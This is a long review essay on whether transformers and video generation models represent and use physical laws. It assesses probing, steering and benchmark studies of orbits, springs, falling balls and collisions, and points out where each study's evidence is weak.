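Two positions are a natural choice for Newton's method because they contain a velocity. If the planet has just moved from r₀ to r₁, a simple update is

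r₂ ≈ r₁ + (r₁ − r₀) + Δt² × acceleration at r₁.

Each step repeats the planet's last displacement, with a correction for gravity. The time step in these experiments was too long for this update to work well on every orbit. A planet on the tightest orbits went round in about 11 steps, so a network that predicted it accurately must have calculated something more complex. Two positions and the time between them are also enough, in principle, to determine the whole ellipse when the sun's mass is fixed and all planets orbit in the same direction. A short context therefore makes Newton's method more likely, but the network could still fit an ellipse.

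Copying could also explain the long-context result. The first 50 positions cover at least one full lap for more than half of the orbits, so a network could do well by finding where the planet was one lap earlier and copying what came next. Giving the planet a sudden kick would help distinguish the methods. A network that computes forces from the last two positions would follow the new orbit almost immediately, while one that fits an ellipse to a hundred positions would mix the old orbit with the new one.

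Networks with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues think this is because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. So training for accurate prediction doesn't favor Newton's method here. The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* says the curve-fitting strategy "does not reflect the true physical mechanism", but the strategy is still exact for a lone planet. Liu is less concerned in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, arguing that several world models can be equally good until the tasks become more varied. Liu adds that curve fitting fails for chaotic motion, where Newton's method still applies.

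### Did fine-tuning erase the force?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that Vafa and colleagues tested for force by fine-tuning the network, which changes it and may destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to reveal. Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and tested it on 50 sets of systems outside the training range.

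| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

After full fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance from its star were harder to read from the deeper layers, while the masses were as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The network could fit those examples without keeping the quantities it needed for other examples.

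They also found the opposite error, in which a network that had failed to learn a supernova simulation looked competent after full fine-tuning. Its correlation for the energy was 0.71, although a probe on the unchanged network found almost nothing. Fine-tuning can evidently either hide what a network has learned or teach it something new, so the false laws in the table above are weaker evidence than they first appeared.

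But the probe doesn't show that the original network computed orbits from forces. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, below the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found in the network they classed as Keplerian, though Internò's test systems were less familiar. A force with a typical error of 25% also couldn't produce such accurate orbits by itself. For a given pair of masses, gravity's strength depends only on distance, so any network that tracks distance will contain something that resembles the force.

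Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, retrained orbit transformers on 100,000 single-planet systems and tested whether they could learn the direction of the force from 25 examples per orbit. They scored each predicted arrow by the cosine of its angle from the true one, so 1 is perfect. The ordinary transformer averaged 0.34, about the score for an arrow 70 degrees off, even though the force always points at the star. The best variant predicted positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its internal description of a planet changes from one moment to the next. It scored 0.54, but that result comes from only one pretraining run. Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network, so Internò's objection applies to these scores too.

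Their tests of generated orbits avoid that problem. Training the network to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut its average squared position error from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU and helped in all five pairs of runs. Adding a calculation of how the bodies move relative to each other also reduced the position error but made angular momentum drift more, so more accurate positions don't guarantee that an orbit conserves angular momentum better.

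In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) propose criteria for whether a network uses a given method, based on probing its internal quantities and altering them. If it does, the method's intermediate quantities should be readable inside the network, be clearer in networks that predict better, and account for much of the activity in some part of the network. Changing one of these quantities should also change the output as it would in the method. On a warm-up task, multiplying by an unknown number, they tried to change that number inside 25 small transformers. The change worked fully in four, partly in five and failed in the rest.

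They then studied a weight on a spring, giving the networks its position x and velocity v at each moment. They found traces of three numerical methods, but the best match was an exact jump from one moment to the next:

x_next = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt),

with a similar formula for velocity, where ω sets how fast the weight bobs. This method goes through the frames in order, as a simulator does, but it has no error however long the time step is. A network can therefore step from frame to frame and still use an exact shortcut within each step.

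### From orbits to video

None of these networks generated video, so applying the results to video models is an inference. HunyuanVideo 1.5 generates all 31 slices of a five-second clip jointly and can use them all at once, which is much closer to Liu and colleagues' long contexts than to their short ones. If the same preference holds, a video model would tend to fit a whole path to a thrown ball instead of working out its acceleration from one frame to the next. A ball in free flight follows a parabola, so the fit could be exact.

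Real footage may strengthen this preference. Suppose a ball's 2-metre fall fills a picture 720 pixels high. At 30 frames per second, gravity increases the distance the ball moves between frames by about 4 pixels each time, while one position in HunyuanVideo's latent covers 16 pixels. A curve through many frames gives a better estimate of such a small change than two neighbouring frames do.

There are also reasons to doubt the inference. Video models train on collisions, splashes and people as well as smooth arcs, and Liu expects varied tasks to favour a method that works for all of them. The lamps in the earthquake study followed irregular shaking that no fixed family of curves describes. Diaz Chao and colleagues found that joint generation did badly with several colliding balls. Fitting a path would be least useful there, but too little serial depth could explain the result equally well.

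Restricting a video model to two frames would probably cause worse problems, since it would lose track of anything that went out of view for longer. Liu suggests giving some attention heads a short range, for forces, and letting others span the whole clip. To test the inference directly, researchers could train two video models on clips of a single planet, identical except that only one has short-range attention, and then test both on clips with a second planet heavy enough to bend the first one's path.

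## Are physical quantities represented inside video models, and are they used?

The studies of balls and lamps compared generated videos with equations, and the orbit studies examined the internals of networks that don't produce images. In 2026, several groups recorded the activations of video models and tried to decode speed, momentum and gravity from them. They could decode a good deal, but it is much less clear that the models use these quantities to produce motion.

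### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher has 200 clips of a rolling ball and knows the ball's speed in each. The researcher runs every clip through the network and records the activations at one layer, a long list of numbers h. A linear probe predicts the speed y with a weighted sum,

ŷ = w · h + b,

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖².

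The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with more weights than clips could fit any 200 speeds exactly, even random ones. For the same reason, the probe is scored only on clips it wasn't trained on. The usual score is again R², which is negative when a probe does worse than always guessing the average.

The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the speed itself from any complete record of the footage, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Even a simple probe needs controls. Researchers can shuffle the labels among the clips and check that the score falls to chance. They can train the same probe on the network's input to measure how much easier the network has made the quantity to read. They also have to look for incidental cues that correlate with the answer.

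In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) probed the video model CogVideoX-2B with clips from seven other generators, which people had rated for physical common sense. The activations grouped mainly by which generator had made the clip. If one generator makes more plausible clips than the others, a probe can score well by recognising its style. When Tang and colleagues trained and tested the probe on one generator's clips at a time, it ranked a plausible clip above an implausible one only 53% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

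Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a quantity can be decoded from a model's internal representations. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) points out that a model can ignore a parameter that a probe extracts, or use one that no linear probe extracts.

### Running the sampler backwards

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a generator's activations separate possible events from impossible ones. Its clips came from two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel, in which objects may vanish behind a screen, change shape while hidden or pass through each other.

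A generator starts from noise, so it has no ready-made activations for somebody else's clip. Esmati and colleagues got them by running the sampler in reverse. Ordinary generation moves the latent against v, the network's estimate of the direction from clip to noise, and the reverse run moves it along v in small steps of size Δ:

z_{s+Δ} ≈ z_s + Δ v(z_s, s).

After 100 steps the clip has turned into noise, and ordinary generation from that noise reproduces the clip with minor flaws. The researchers trained one probe per layer at the halfway point to label each clip possible or impossible, then averaged the probes' accuracy across layers.

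The smallest Wan 2.1 model averaged 81.27%. For comparison, the researchers also probed four encoders, networks that turn a video into an internal description but don't generate footage. One of them, the ViT-L version of Meta's V-JEPA 2, averaged 71.36%. V-JEPA learns by predicting the description of missing parts of a video instead of their pixels. It had seemed likely to do best, since *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reported over 85% accuracy for a V-JEPA with only 115 million parameters.

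On the compressed clips that the generators take as input, the probe scored 50%, which is chance. The information is still in those clips, because the decoder can rebuild the whole video from them, including the impossible event. Esmati and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the signal is absent from the input and emerges inside the transformer. The transformer puts the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out, which is still a real finding because nobody trained the network to tell the two kinds of clip apart.

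To find out which layers matter for generation, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while Wan generated clips, then used their probes to score how implausible the clips were. Noise in the first nine layers had the largest effect, peaking around layers 3 to 5, even though the probes worked best at layer 22. But noise added to an early layer passes through every later one and could spoil the whole picture, and a probe trained on clean clips may score a spoiled picture as physically implausible.

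When Esmati and colleagues used 20 reverse steps instead of 100, the noise still reproduced the clip well, but the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. They think the physical signal belongs to the exact path between clip and noise, which large steps miss. However, by the halfway point of a 100-step run, the latent has been through 50 passes of the network instead of 10, and the extra passes may account for some of the probe's higher accuracy.

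### A different winner

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, got a different ranking. They compared versions of V-JEPA, VideoMAE (an encoder that learns by filling in hidden patches of pixels) and the generator LTX-Video. They trained linear probes and a stronger probe with its own attention layers, which let it compare tokens from different moments.

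The scoring was also strict. In the benchmark IntPhys 2, each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and a scene counts only if both possible clips score above both impossible ones. With random scores, this would happen in one scene out of six. In the other benchmark, MVP, clips come in nearly identical pairs with opposite answers, and the probe gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

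| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attention | MVP, linear | MVP, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

V-JEPA came first on MVP and VideoMAE on IntPhys 2, both with the attention probe. With linear probes, LTX-Video was slightly ahead of V-JEPA on both benchmarks. Esmati and colleagues, who used only linear probes, also tested generators and encoders on IntPhys 2. All of these models scored between about 55% and 68% per clip, with neither group clearly ahead. The two studies roughly agree where they used the same benchmark and the same kind of probe.

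Much of the remaining gap probably comes from averaging over layers. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys. Accuracy stayed near 50% for the first third of the network, jumped to 85–95%, then declined towards the output. If a third of the layers scored 50% and the rest 85%, the average would be 73%, close to the 71% that Esmati and colleagues report, though their figure also covers InfLevel. Punzo and colleagues took the best result from four depths, so V-JEPA's weak early layers didn't lower its score.

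They also gave LTX-Video only 16 frames per clip, while Esmati and colleagues gave it 97. They didn't test Wan, the strongest generator in the other study. Their IntPhys 2 test set had just 51 scenes, so each scene changes the score by about 2 percentage points. I would not rank training methods based on either study.

Punzo and colleagues' controls are more useful than their ranking. When they shuffled the labels, the attention probe's score for V-JEPA on MVP fell from 95% to 10%, so the probe's own power couldn't explain its success. Shuffling the frames cut LTX-Video's MVP score from 84% to 35%, as it should if the probe relies on motion. But on IntPhys 2, shuffling the frames made no difference to the linear and attention probes on V-JEPA 2.1, the newest version. Those probes did much worse with one frame repeated, so they needed several frames but evidently not in order, which means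 they can't have been following the course of events.

### Speed, direction and plausibility in V-JEPA

Joseph and colleagues also used simulated clips of a single ball to test which quantities can be read at which depth. They could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers. Its direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the model, as did the difference between possible and impossible events.

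In a simple physics engine, these quantities would depend on one another. Joseph and colleagues looked for such dependence in V-JEPA and mostly didn't find it. Acceleration was readable as early as velocity, with no sign that the network had derived one from the other. The activation patterns for direction and for plausibility overlapped no more than random patterns of the same size would. Direction was spread over dozens of dimensions rather than one or two. They conclude that V-JEPA's physics looks more like a collection of task-specific rules than an engine with a compact, reusable state.

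Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Every ball in the acceleration clips started from rest under a constant force, so the distance it covered in a given time was proportional to its acceleration. A probe could read acceleration from distance alone, even if the network hadn't computed acceleration. The lack of overlap between direction of motion and plausibility isn't very surprising, since a physics engine wouldn't need direction of motion to detect that a cube had turned into a cone.

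The best evidence that the model uses physical quantities came from blocking attention between nearby patches and moments in the layers about a third of the way through the model. In one version, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78% to 62%, while the ability to classify still photographs hardly changed. Both physical tasks therefore depend on comparing nearby places over short intervals. Joseph and colleagues could also change the direction that a separate probe decoded, but V-JEPA doesn't generate video, so they couldn't check whether a ball would have moved differently.

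### Gravity at the ball

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed three large generators for physical quantities rather than plausibility. They used a simulator to make 200 clips each of a ball rolling, two balls colliding and a ball flying through the air, so they knew every speed and mass exactly. Gravity varied between clips from 0.14 to 0.26 metres per second squared, around a fiftieth of Earth's, which was low enough to keep the flying ball in the air for the whole 3.4-second clip.

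Kneifl and colleagues added noise to each clip, passed it through the network once and trained linear probes on the activations. One set of probes averaged over all the tokens. The other averaged over only the 1% or 2% of tokens around the object. These are the R² scores when noise and clip were equally strong:

| What the probe read | Wan 2.1 (14B) | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
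| Speed of rolling ball, at the ball | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gravity, at the ball | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Gravity, all tokens | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Gravity, from the network's input at the ball | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Total momentum of two balls, at the balls | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Total momentum of two balls, all tokens | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Gravity could be read almost only at the ball. Patches of the same size on the opposite side of the picture gave much lower scores. Total momentum was slightly easier to read from the whole picture, which makes sense because it depends on both balls. In Open-Sora, though, momentum was no easier to read from the activations than from the input. Shuffling the labels reduced the scores for all quantities to chance.

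A single frame can't show gravity, because gravity is the rate at which the ball's speed changes. Yet a probe on the activations for one slice of the latent recovered it with an R² between 0.41 and 0.81, compared with about 0.1 from the same slice of the clean latent. The network had combined information from several moments and stored it in the activations at the ball's position.

The probes also worked on scenes they hadn't been trained on. Kneifl and colleagues changed the floor, replaced the ball with a soda can, moved the camera or added three more balls. After they rescaled the probes' output using ten clips of the new scene, the typical R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora. When only the floor pattern changed, Wan's R² for speed was 0.42 before rescaling and 0.88 after, whereas in a physics engine the number for a ball's speed doesn't depend on the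 floor pattern.

### Speeds from after the collision

In the clips with two balls, each ball has one speed before the collision and another after it. Kneifl and colleagues tried to read the later speed from slices before the collision, and the earlier speed from slices after it. They compared each score with the score for reading the same speed from slices in which the ball was moving at that speed.

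| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later speed, read before the collision | 80% | 57% | 51% |
| Earlier speed, read after the collision | 67% | 51% | 10% |

The ball's speeds before and after the collision were nearly unrelated across clips (a correlation of 0.22), so the probe couldn't have derived one from the other. Activations from before the collision already contain much of the information about the ball's speed after it.

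We would expect this from joint generation, where every slice can attend to every other slice. In a simulation that steps through time, the slice before the collision would hold the current positions and velocities, and the later speed would appear only after the simulation had computed the collision. In all three models, information flowed backwards in time at least as well as forwards.

The network received the whole clip with noise added, so the later speed was in its input, and attention could carry it back to the earlier slices. This result therefore shouldn't be called a forecast. Replacing everything after the collision with pure noise would be a fairer test of prediction. The researchers also made this comparison at only one layer, in the middle of the network, so a short chain of updates could still occur in the first few layers.

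### Turning the ball round

Researchers can test whether a generator uses the information a probe detects by pushing its activations along the probe's direction during generation and checking how the video changes. Kneifl and colleagues chose 52 starting noises from which each model generated a ball rolling left. During the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, they turned the activations at one layer about a quarter of the way towards the pattern for rolling right.

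| Change | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards rolling right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt stating that the ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push in the opposite direction | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of balls that rolled right instead of left. The push overrode the prompt in some clips from every model, so activations of this kind do influence motion. However, it failed more often than it worked, and it could also spoil the clip. After the opposite push, which should have kept the balls rolling left, only 77%, 50% and 33% clearly did so. In the other clips, the ball moved ambiguously or the video broke down.

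Kneifl and colleagues could steer motion left or right, but could not steer speed or gravity. Steering worked only with a separate push for every token. A single push applied to all tokens either did nothing or ruined the video. This makes the result harder to interpret, because separate pushes for every place and moment can specify where the ball should appear in each time slice. The pushes might have produced a path to the right without changing anything that represents direction. They also acted on all the time slices at once, so the result can't show whether a change at one moment carries forward to the next.

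### Red springs and blue springs

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* that a model can represent the right motion without using it. They trained a joint-generation model on clips of weights bobbing on springs, in which red weights always bobbed slowly and blue ones quickly. Then they showed the model a red weight bobbing quickly and let it continue the clip.

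The model often slowed the weight down to match its colour. Over the full range of colours, models at the end of training followed the observed motion in 60% of tests, compared with the 50% expected from a model that used colour alone.

Wang and colleagues compared the activations for two clips with the same fast motion, one with a red weight and the other with a blue weight. Adding the difference to the red clip's activations restored the fast motion. They then reduced such differences to four numbers, which they could predict for a new clip from the weight's position and velocity in the last observed frame. In 86% of new cases, the predicted edit changed the frequency by an amount within 25% of the correct change. In a version with falling objects, an edit calculated from the desired strength of gravity alone typically achieved 97% of the required change.

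The edit worked only in the early layers, up to between the third and the sixth of 30 in the three models examined most closely. By then, attention had copied the motion from the observed frames into the frames still to be generated. The signal for fast motion was still measurable in the last layer, but the same edit no longer affected the video. The models seem to work out each new frame from the observed motion rather than pass a state from one frame to the next, although the new frames may still exchange some information.

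Training order made a large difference in the small Wan model. It followed the observed motion in 9.4% of the conflicting cases when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it directly on the coloured springs, and in 80.5% when it first learned the same motions from colourless clips.

When the edits made the weight bob faster, they also shifted its colour towards blue. They may therefore have partly switched the model from one learned combination, slow and red, to another, fast and blue. Choosing between two familiar kinds of motion is much simpler than applying the law of a spring.

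### States without a law

A probe for speed and a probe for gravity can both succeed in a network that never combines the two. For a thrown ball, a network applying the law would change the velocity in one slice by gravity times the interval and use the result in the next slice. A network that instead fitted a smooth arc to the noisy clip would contain the same velocities and gravity. Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge that their probes read states and not the law that relates them. Testing for the law would require altering the velocity in one slice of a generated clip and checking whether the ball's later positions change by the right amount.

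It is also unclear why models with such readable states produce impossible motion. Esmati and colleagues suggest in their subtitle that video models "know more than they show", but they and Kneifl's team read the physics from a network that had already been given a finished clip. A model that starts from a still picture has no motion to recover. *Motion Without State* (2026) tested that situation and found that objects' speed depended on the slope drawn beneath them and little on their earlier motion. It also found that contacts followed no consistent law for the material and that nothing kept the objects' energy within bounds.

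With the coloured springs, the model follows a misleading cue and leaves the correct motion unused, but a slow spring is physically possible, unlike a ball that hangs in the air. The basketball study traced that kind of failure to attention heads that settled the ball's height too early, and it tracked only where the network was placing the ball. Probing for velocity and gravity while a model generates such a clip would help show whether it has the correct state. If the probe reads a falling ball while the footage shows a hovering one, the model has failed to use a correct state. If the probe reads a speed of zero, the model never had the correct state in that clip, even if it can recover one from a clip it didn't generate.

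## What mistakes do released video models make, and what do they reveal?

Suppose a released video model shows a dropped ball landing half a second late. The model may have imitated slow-motion footage, which would be a heuristic. It may have misread the opening frame as showing a ball that something was holding up. The prompt may not have specified when the ball was released, or the network may have computed the fall correctly but rendered it badly. Researchers can see only the videos from a closed model such as Google's Veo, so they need tests in which these causes produce different mistakes.

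### Filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues ran each of the 66 experiments in Physics-IQ twice and filmed them from three angles, for a total of 396 eight-second clips. In one experiment, somebody puts a kettlebell on a paper cup. The model receives the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of that footage, usually with a written description of the scene. It must then generate the next five seconds.

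The cameras never move, so a changing pixel usually means something moved there. One measure is the number of pixels where something moved in both the real and the generated clip, divided by the number where something moved in either. Two more measures also account for when or how much movement occurred, and a fourth compares the pixels directly. The combined score is 100 if a generated clip matches the recording as well as a second take of the same experiment does.

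In the original scores, which are now out of date, Google's VideoPoet led with 29.5 and the first Sora came last with 10.0. Motamed and colleagues also measured realism, by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick out the generated clip from a pair. Gemini misidentified Sora's clips most often. Across the eight models, realism and physics scores had a correlation of −0.46, which was not statistically significant. Realism clearly doesn't guarantee good physics, but this correlation adds little evidence of that. Without Sora it would be about +0.2, and Sora lost points partly because it kept cutting to new shots, which isn't a mistake about physics.

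Some individual errors suggest that the models use shortcuts. In a scene where a burning match entered water, Runway's Gen 3 made a candle appear and light up. The likely cause is a heuristic, since lit matches and candles often appear together in footage. Poor rendering doesn't explain the candle, because the pictures looked photorealistic. Another model, Lumiere, turned a red pool table green as soon as it started generating. Similarly, the small models that Kang and colleagues trained changed unfamiliar objects into familiar ones.

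### One model, two very different scores

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) checked the Physics-IQ benchmark and found that 69 of its 198 test clips had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a rubber duck sitting still on a table, and Wan 2.2 added a hand that touched it. Another didn't give the speed of a tennis ball rolling towards a duck, and in HunyuanVideo 1.5's clip the ball stopped. In the revised prompt, the ball hits the duck, which removes the ambiguity but also gives away part of the outcome.

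Sora 2's score fell from 42.8 in October 2025 to 12.7 in April 2026, with the same prompts and scoring. Rewritten prompts that asked for a locked camera, among other things, raised the April score to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. Camera movement probably accounts for much of the earlier drop too, though Rädsch and colleagues don't establish what had changed. The drop therefore doesn't show that Sora 2 became worse at physics.

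Even with better prompts, none of the six models in the audit scored above 35 on the corrected benchmark. Wan 2.2 scored 32.2. In November 2026, *K2V* reported a score of 55.0 for the same model when a separate planner supplied the keyframes. FLUX 3 [large] scored 51.1 and Odyssey 3 Pro scored 50.0. If the test conditions were similar, much of Wan's difficulty lies in working out what state the scene should reach. But the keyframes may also have helped by keeping the camera and background still.

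The corrected benchmark still compares each clip with one recording. In *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Physics-IQ measures to pairs of real recordings of the same kind of event with slightly different starts. For thrown objects, the overlap in place and time was 0.010, compared with an average of 0.535 for Physics-IQ's own repeated takes. A generated throw that obeys physics could therefore score close to zero if its speed differs from the recording's.

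### Balls that fall as if on the Moon

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, tested a single law. They rendered pictures of sports balls held 0.5 to 4 metres above the ground and had several models generate the drop. From the height h and the time t until impact, they calculated the effective gravity,

g = 2h/t².

No model made objects fall with an average acceleration above 2.27 metres per second squared, compared with 9.81 on Earth and about 1.6 on the Moon. At 2.27, a ball takes 1.33 seconds to fall 2 metres, instead of 0.64 seconds on Earth.

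Slow motion could produce the same result. Playing a clip k times slower divides the apparent gravity by k², so at roughly half speed Earth's gravity would look like 2.27 m/s². The model might also generate motion that fits a larger scene. Adding the height, ball size and camera distance to the prompt made little difference for one model and lowered the apparent gravity for two others.

To test whether the videos were just running in slow motion, the researchers measured each model's average slowdown on 30 clips and sped up another 45 by that factor. This brought the models' average gravity close to Earth's, but individual clips still varied so much that no single playback speed could correct them all.

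A second test doesn't depend on speed or scale at all. Galileo's principle implies that two balls released together fall equal distances in equal times, even if one starts higher. Their landing times should satisfy

t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂,

so a ball dropped from four times the height takes twice as long. Slow motion stretches both times equally and leaves the ratio unchanged. The researchers also measured how much longer the upper ball took to cover the distance that the lower ball had fallen. The correct difference is zero.

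| Model | Average gravity (m/s²) | Range after speeding up | Average extra time for upper ball (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 1.3 to 29 | 6.7 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.8 to 321 | 2.2 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.8 to 49 | −4.2 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.8 to 76 | 4.0 |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.4 to 70 | −2.8 |
| Wan 5B, fine-tuned | 6.43 | 2.4 to 27 | −1.0 |
| Wan 14B, fine-tuned | 5.51 | 2.8 to 19 | 0.1 |

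In Veo 3's clips, the upper ball took over a quarter of a second longer on average, at 24 frames per second. In clips from Wan 5B and Cosmos 2B, it was too fast. Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that larger models do worse, but their figures don't show this clearly. Wan 14B's average gap is smaller than Wan 5B's, and its results vary less.

This is the best evidence here against a simulator with one wrong constant. If a program used lunar gravity for everything, both balls would fall slowly, but they would fall together. Another explanation is possible, because the opening picture shows two balls in mid-air but not their speeds. A model might misread that state and hold one ball still for several frames before letting it go, just as HunyuanVideo left lamps hanging motionless when given a single picture. A late release would also distort the gravity figures if the clock starts at the first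 frame. A ball that hung for half a second and then fell 2 metres correctly would appear to have a gravity of 3.1 m/s². Late release can't fully explain the results, since the balls' positions in successive frames are also too close together, but the impact times alone aren't enough to determine how much it contributes.

A version of Wan that received both the first and last pictures did even worse, with a median gravity of 0.22 m/s². At that rate a 2-metre fall takes 4.3 seconds, and this version always generates five-second clips. It seems to have stretched the fall over most of the clip, when it could have let the ball land and lie still. This suggests that it uses a heuristic to fill the time between the two pictures.

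### What a hundred clips corrected

Thozhiyoor and colleagues then fine-tuned Wan 5B on 100 rendered clips of a single falling ball, training only a small set of added weights. Average gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², about 65% of Earth's, although individual results still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64. Doubling the number of added weights did not help.

The correction carried over to two balls, which the training clips never showed. The average gap shrank from 4.2 frames to about 1. Playing the same motion faster would have shortened every interval to 53% of its former length, leaving a gap of 2.2 frames, so the fine-tuned model had learned more than a change of speed.

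The correction also carried over to real scenes, but less well. On 361 recordings of objects falling onto cluttered surfaces, it reduced the error in the objects' paths by 14%. Cubes sliding down ramps also moved more realistically, though that test had only 12 clips.

The researchers suggest that the model already had most of the relevant knowledge but gave it too little weight, which would explain why 100 clips were enough. But every training clip used Earth's gravity, with drop heights in the same range as the single-ball tests, so a better heuristic for everyday falls could produce the same improvement. Testing the model on a 20-metre drop, or asking it for a fall on Mars, would help show whether it had learned a physical law or only a better heuristic.

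### Asking for a different gravity

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PHYSWEEP*, tested three older open models (LTX-Video, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter) with requests of this kind. They gave each model a simple picture, such as a disc about to fly through the air, and a prompt that named the conditions, for example the Moon or Jupiter. They tracked the disc and calculated the gravity from its path. If the motion follows the request, a graph of measured against requested gravity has a slope of 1. Clips from an ordinary simulator gave a slope of 1.0001, so the measurement works.

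The three models' slopes for the flying disc were −0.015, 0.070 and −0.025. LTX-Video mostly left the disc where it was, even when prompted for violent acceleration. CogVideoX often produced a smooth, convincing arc with the wrong gravity, and the value depended on the seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. Gravity came out at about 11.4 with one seed and about 7.1 with another, whatever value from 5 to 15 was requested.

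The results fit neither of the two failures researchers had expected. They thought a model might always return to a familiar value, such as Earth's gravity, or might stick at the edge of the familiar range, as case-based copying would predict. Averaging over seeds would have hidden the pattern, because it would give a value that no individual clip showed.

Similarly, in the few usable clips of bouncing balls from CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter, the ball kept nearly all its speed at each bounce, regardless of how springy the researchers had asked for it to be.

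Khanbayov and Kurban rightly say that these models ignored the requested physics, but the models could still have learned a law. A simulator that ignored the prompt and took its value of gravity from the starting noise would draw the same smooth arcs. The models may have failed only to connect words to motion. Khanbayov and Kurban tried using two pictures instead of words to indicate the gravity to DynamiCrafter, but then the disc hardly fell at all. Putting two balls in one clip would show whether the starting noise sets one gravity for the whole scene. The study of falling balls included such clips, but it tested different models.

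The results are also limited. Ten of the 18 combinations of model and physical quantity produced no measurable motion, and in several others the evidence was too weak to show that the seed determined the result. Plain discs on simple backgrounds are unlike most training footage, so more realistic scenes might give different results, as might newer models.

### Energy that doesn't stay constant

A law can be tested without knowing the right outcome if some quantity has to stay constant. For a ball falling without air resistance, the energy per kilogram is

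E/m = ½v² + gy,

where v is its speed and y is its height. A ball released 2 metres up starts with 19.6 joules per kilogram, all from its height, and has the same amount just before landing, all from its speed. If a generated ball drifted down at a steady 3 metres per second, the total would drop from 24.1 to 4.5.

Morpheus, the benchmark that Tragoudaras and colleagues built from about 130 filmed experiments, checks these quantities in falls, throws, collisions and pendulums. It also checks whether a path fits the equation of motion. Any path that obeys the physics can score well, even if it differs from the recording. Real clips scored at least 0.90 on each check. The best model had a combined score of 0.66.

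Models that started from one picture scored 0.50 at best, compared with 0.59 for models that saw several frames, so some of the failures probably come from missing information about speed. The score of 0.66 came from a version of Wan 2.1 that received the first and last pictures. That score can be consistent with the very slow falls from the similar version of Wan described above, because the check against the equation of motion ignores absolute scale. A ball that accelerates steadily at a small fraction of Earth's gravity can still pass it.

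Morpheus discarded many clips before these checks because an object vanished, multiplied or hardly moved. LTX-Video and PyramidalFlow often produced clips in which nothing moved. The prompts described the motion, so ambiguity is a poor explanation for a book that stays still when it should slide. Veo 3 and Kling seldom produced still clips, but they lost or duplicated objects, especially with double pendulums. The cause could be a loss of state or a drawing error, and the results don't show which because Morpheus didn't analyse the motion in these clips.

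### Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1

*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on 436 opening pictures with instructions. In one, someone is about to whip a tablecloth off a table, and the model has to show what happens. Another AI model then answers questions about the finished clip, such as what changed, in what order and why. Questions about order and causes count for more, so a clip can't score well just by ending with the right picture.

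The closed models Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1 Fast scored 39.8 and 35.3 out of 100, while the six open models scored between 14 and 18. Open models did especially badly on order and causes, where their accuracy was 54% to 63% of their overall accuracy, compared with 84% for Seedance and 91% for Veo. Drawing the wrong objects therefore doesn't explain most of the gap between open and closed models.

These totals are a poor measure of mechanics specifically, because some cases involve predicting what date a calendar will show tomorrow or what a stranger will do about a dropped wallet. *PVBench* (2026) measures physical motion more directly. It found that Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3 and four other models remained weak on collisions, forces and energy, though some of them scored high for appearance.

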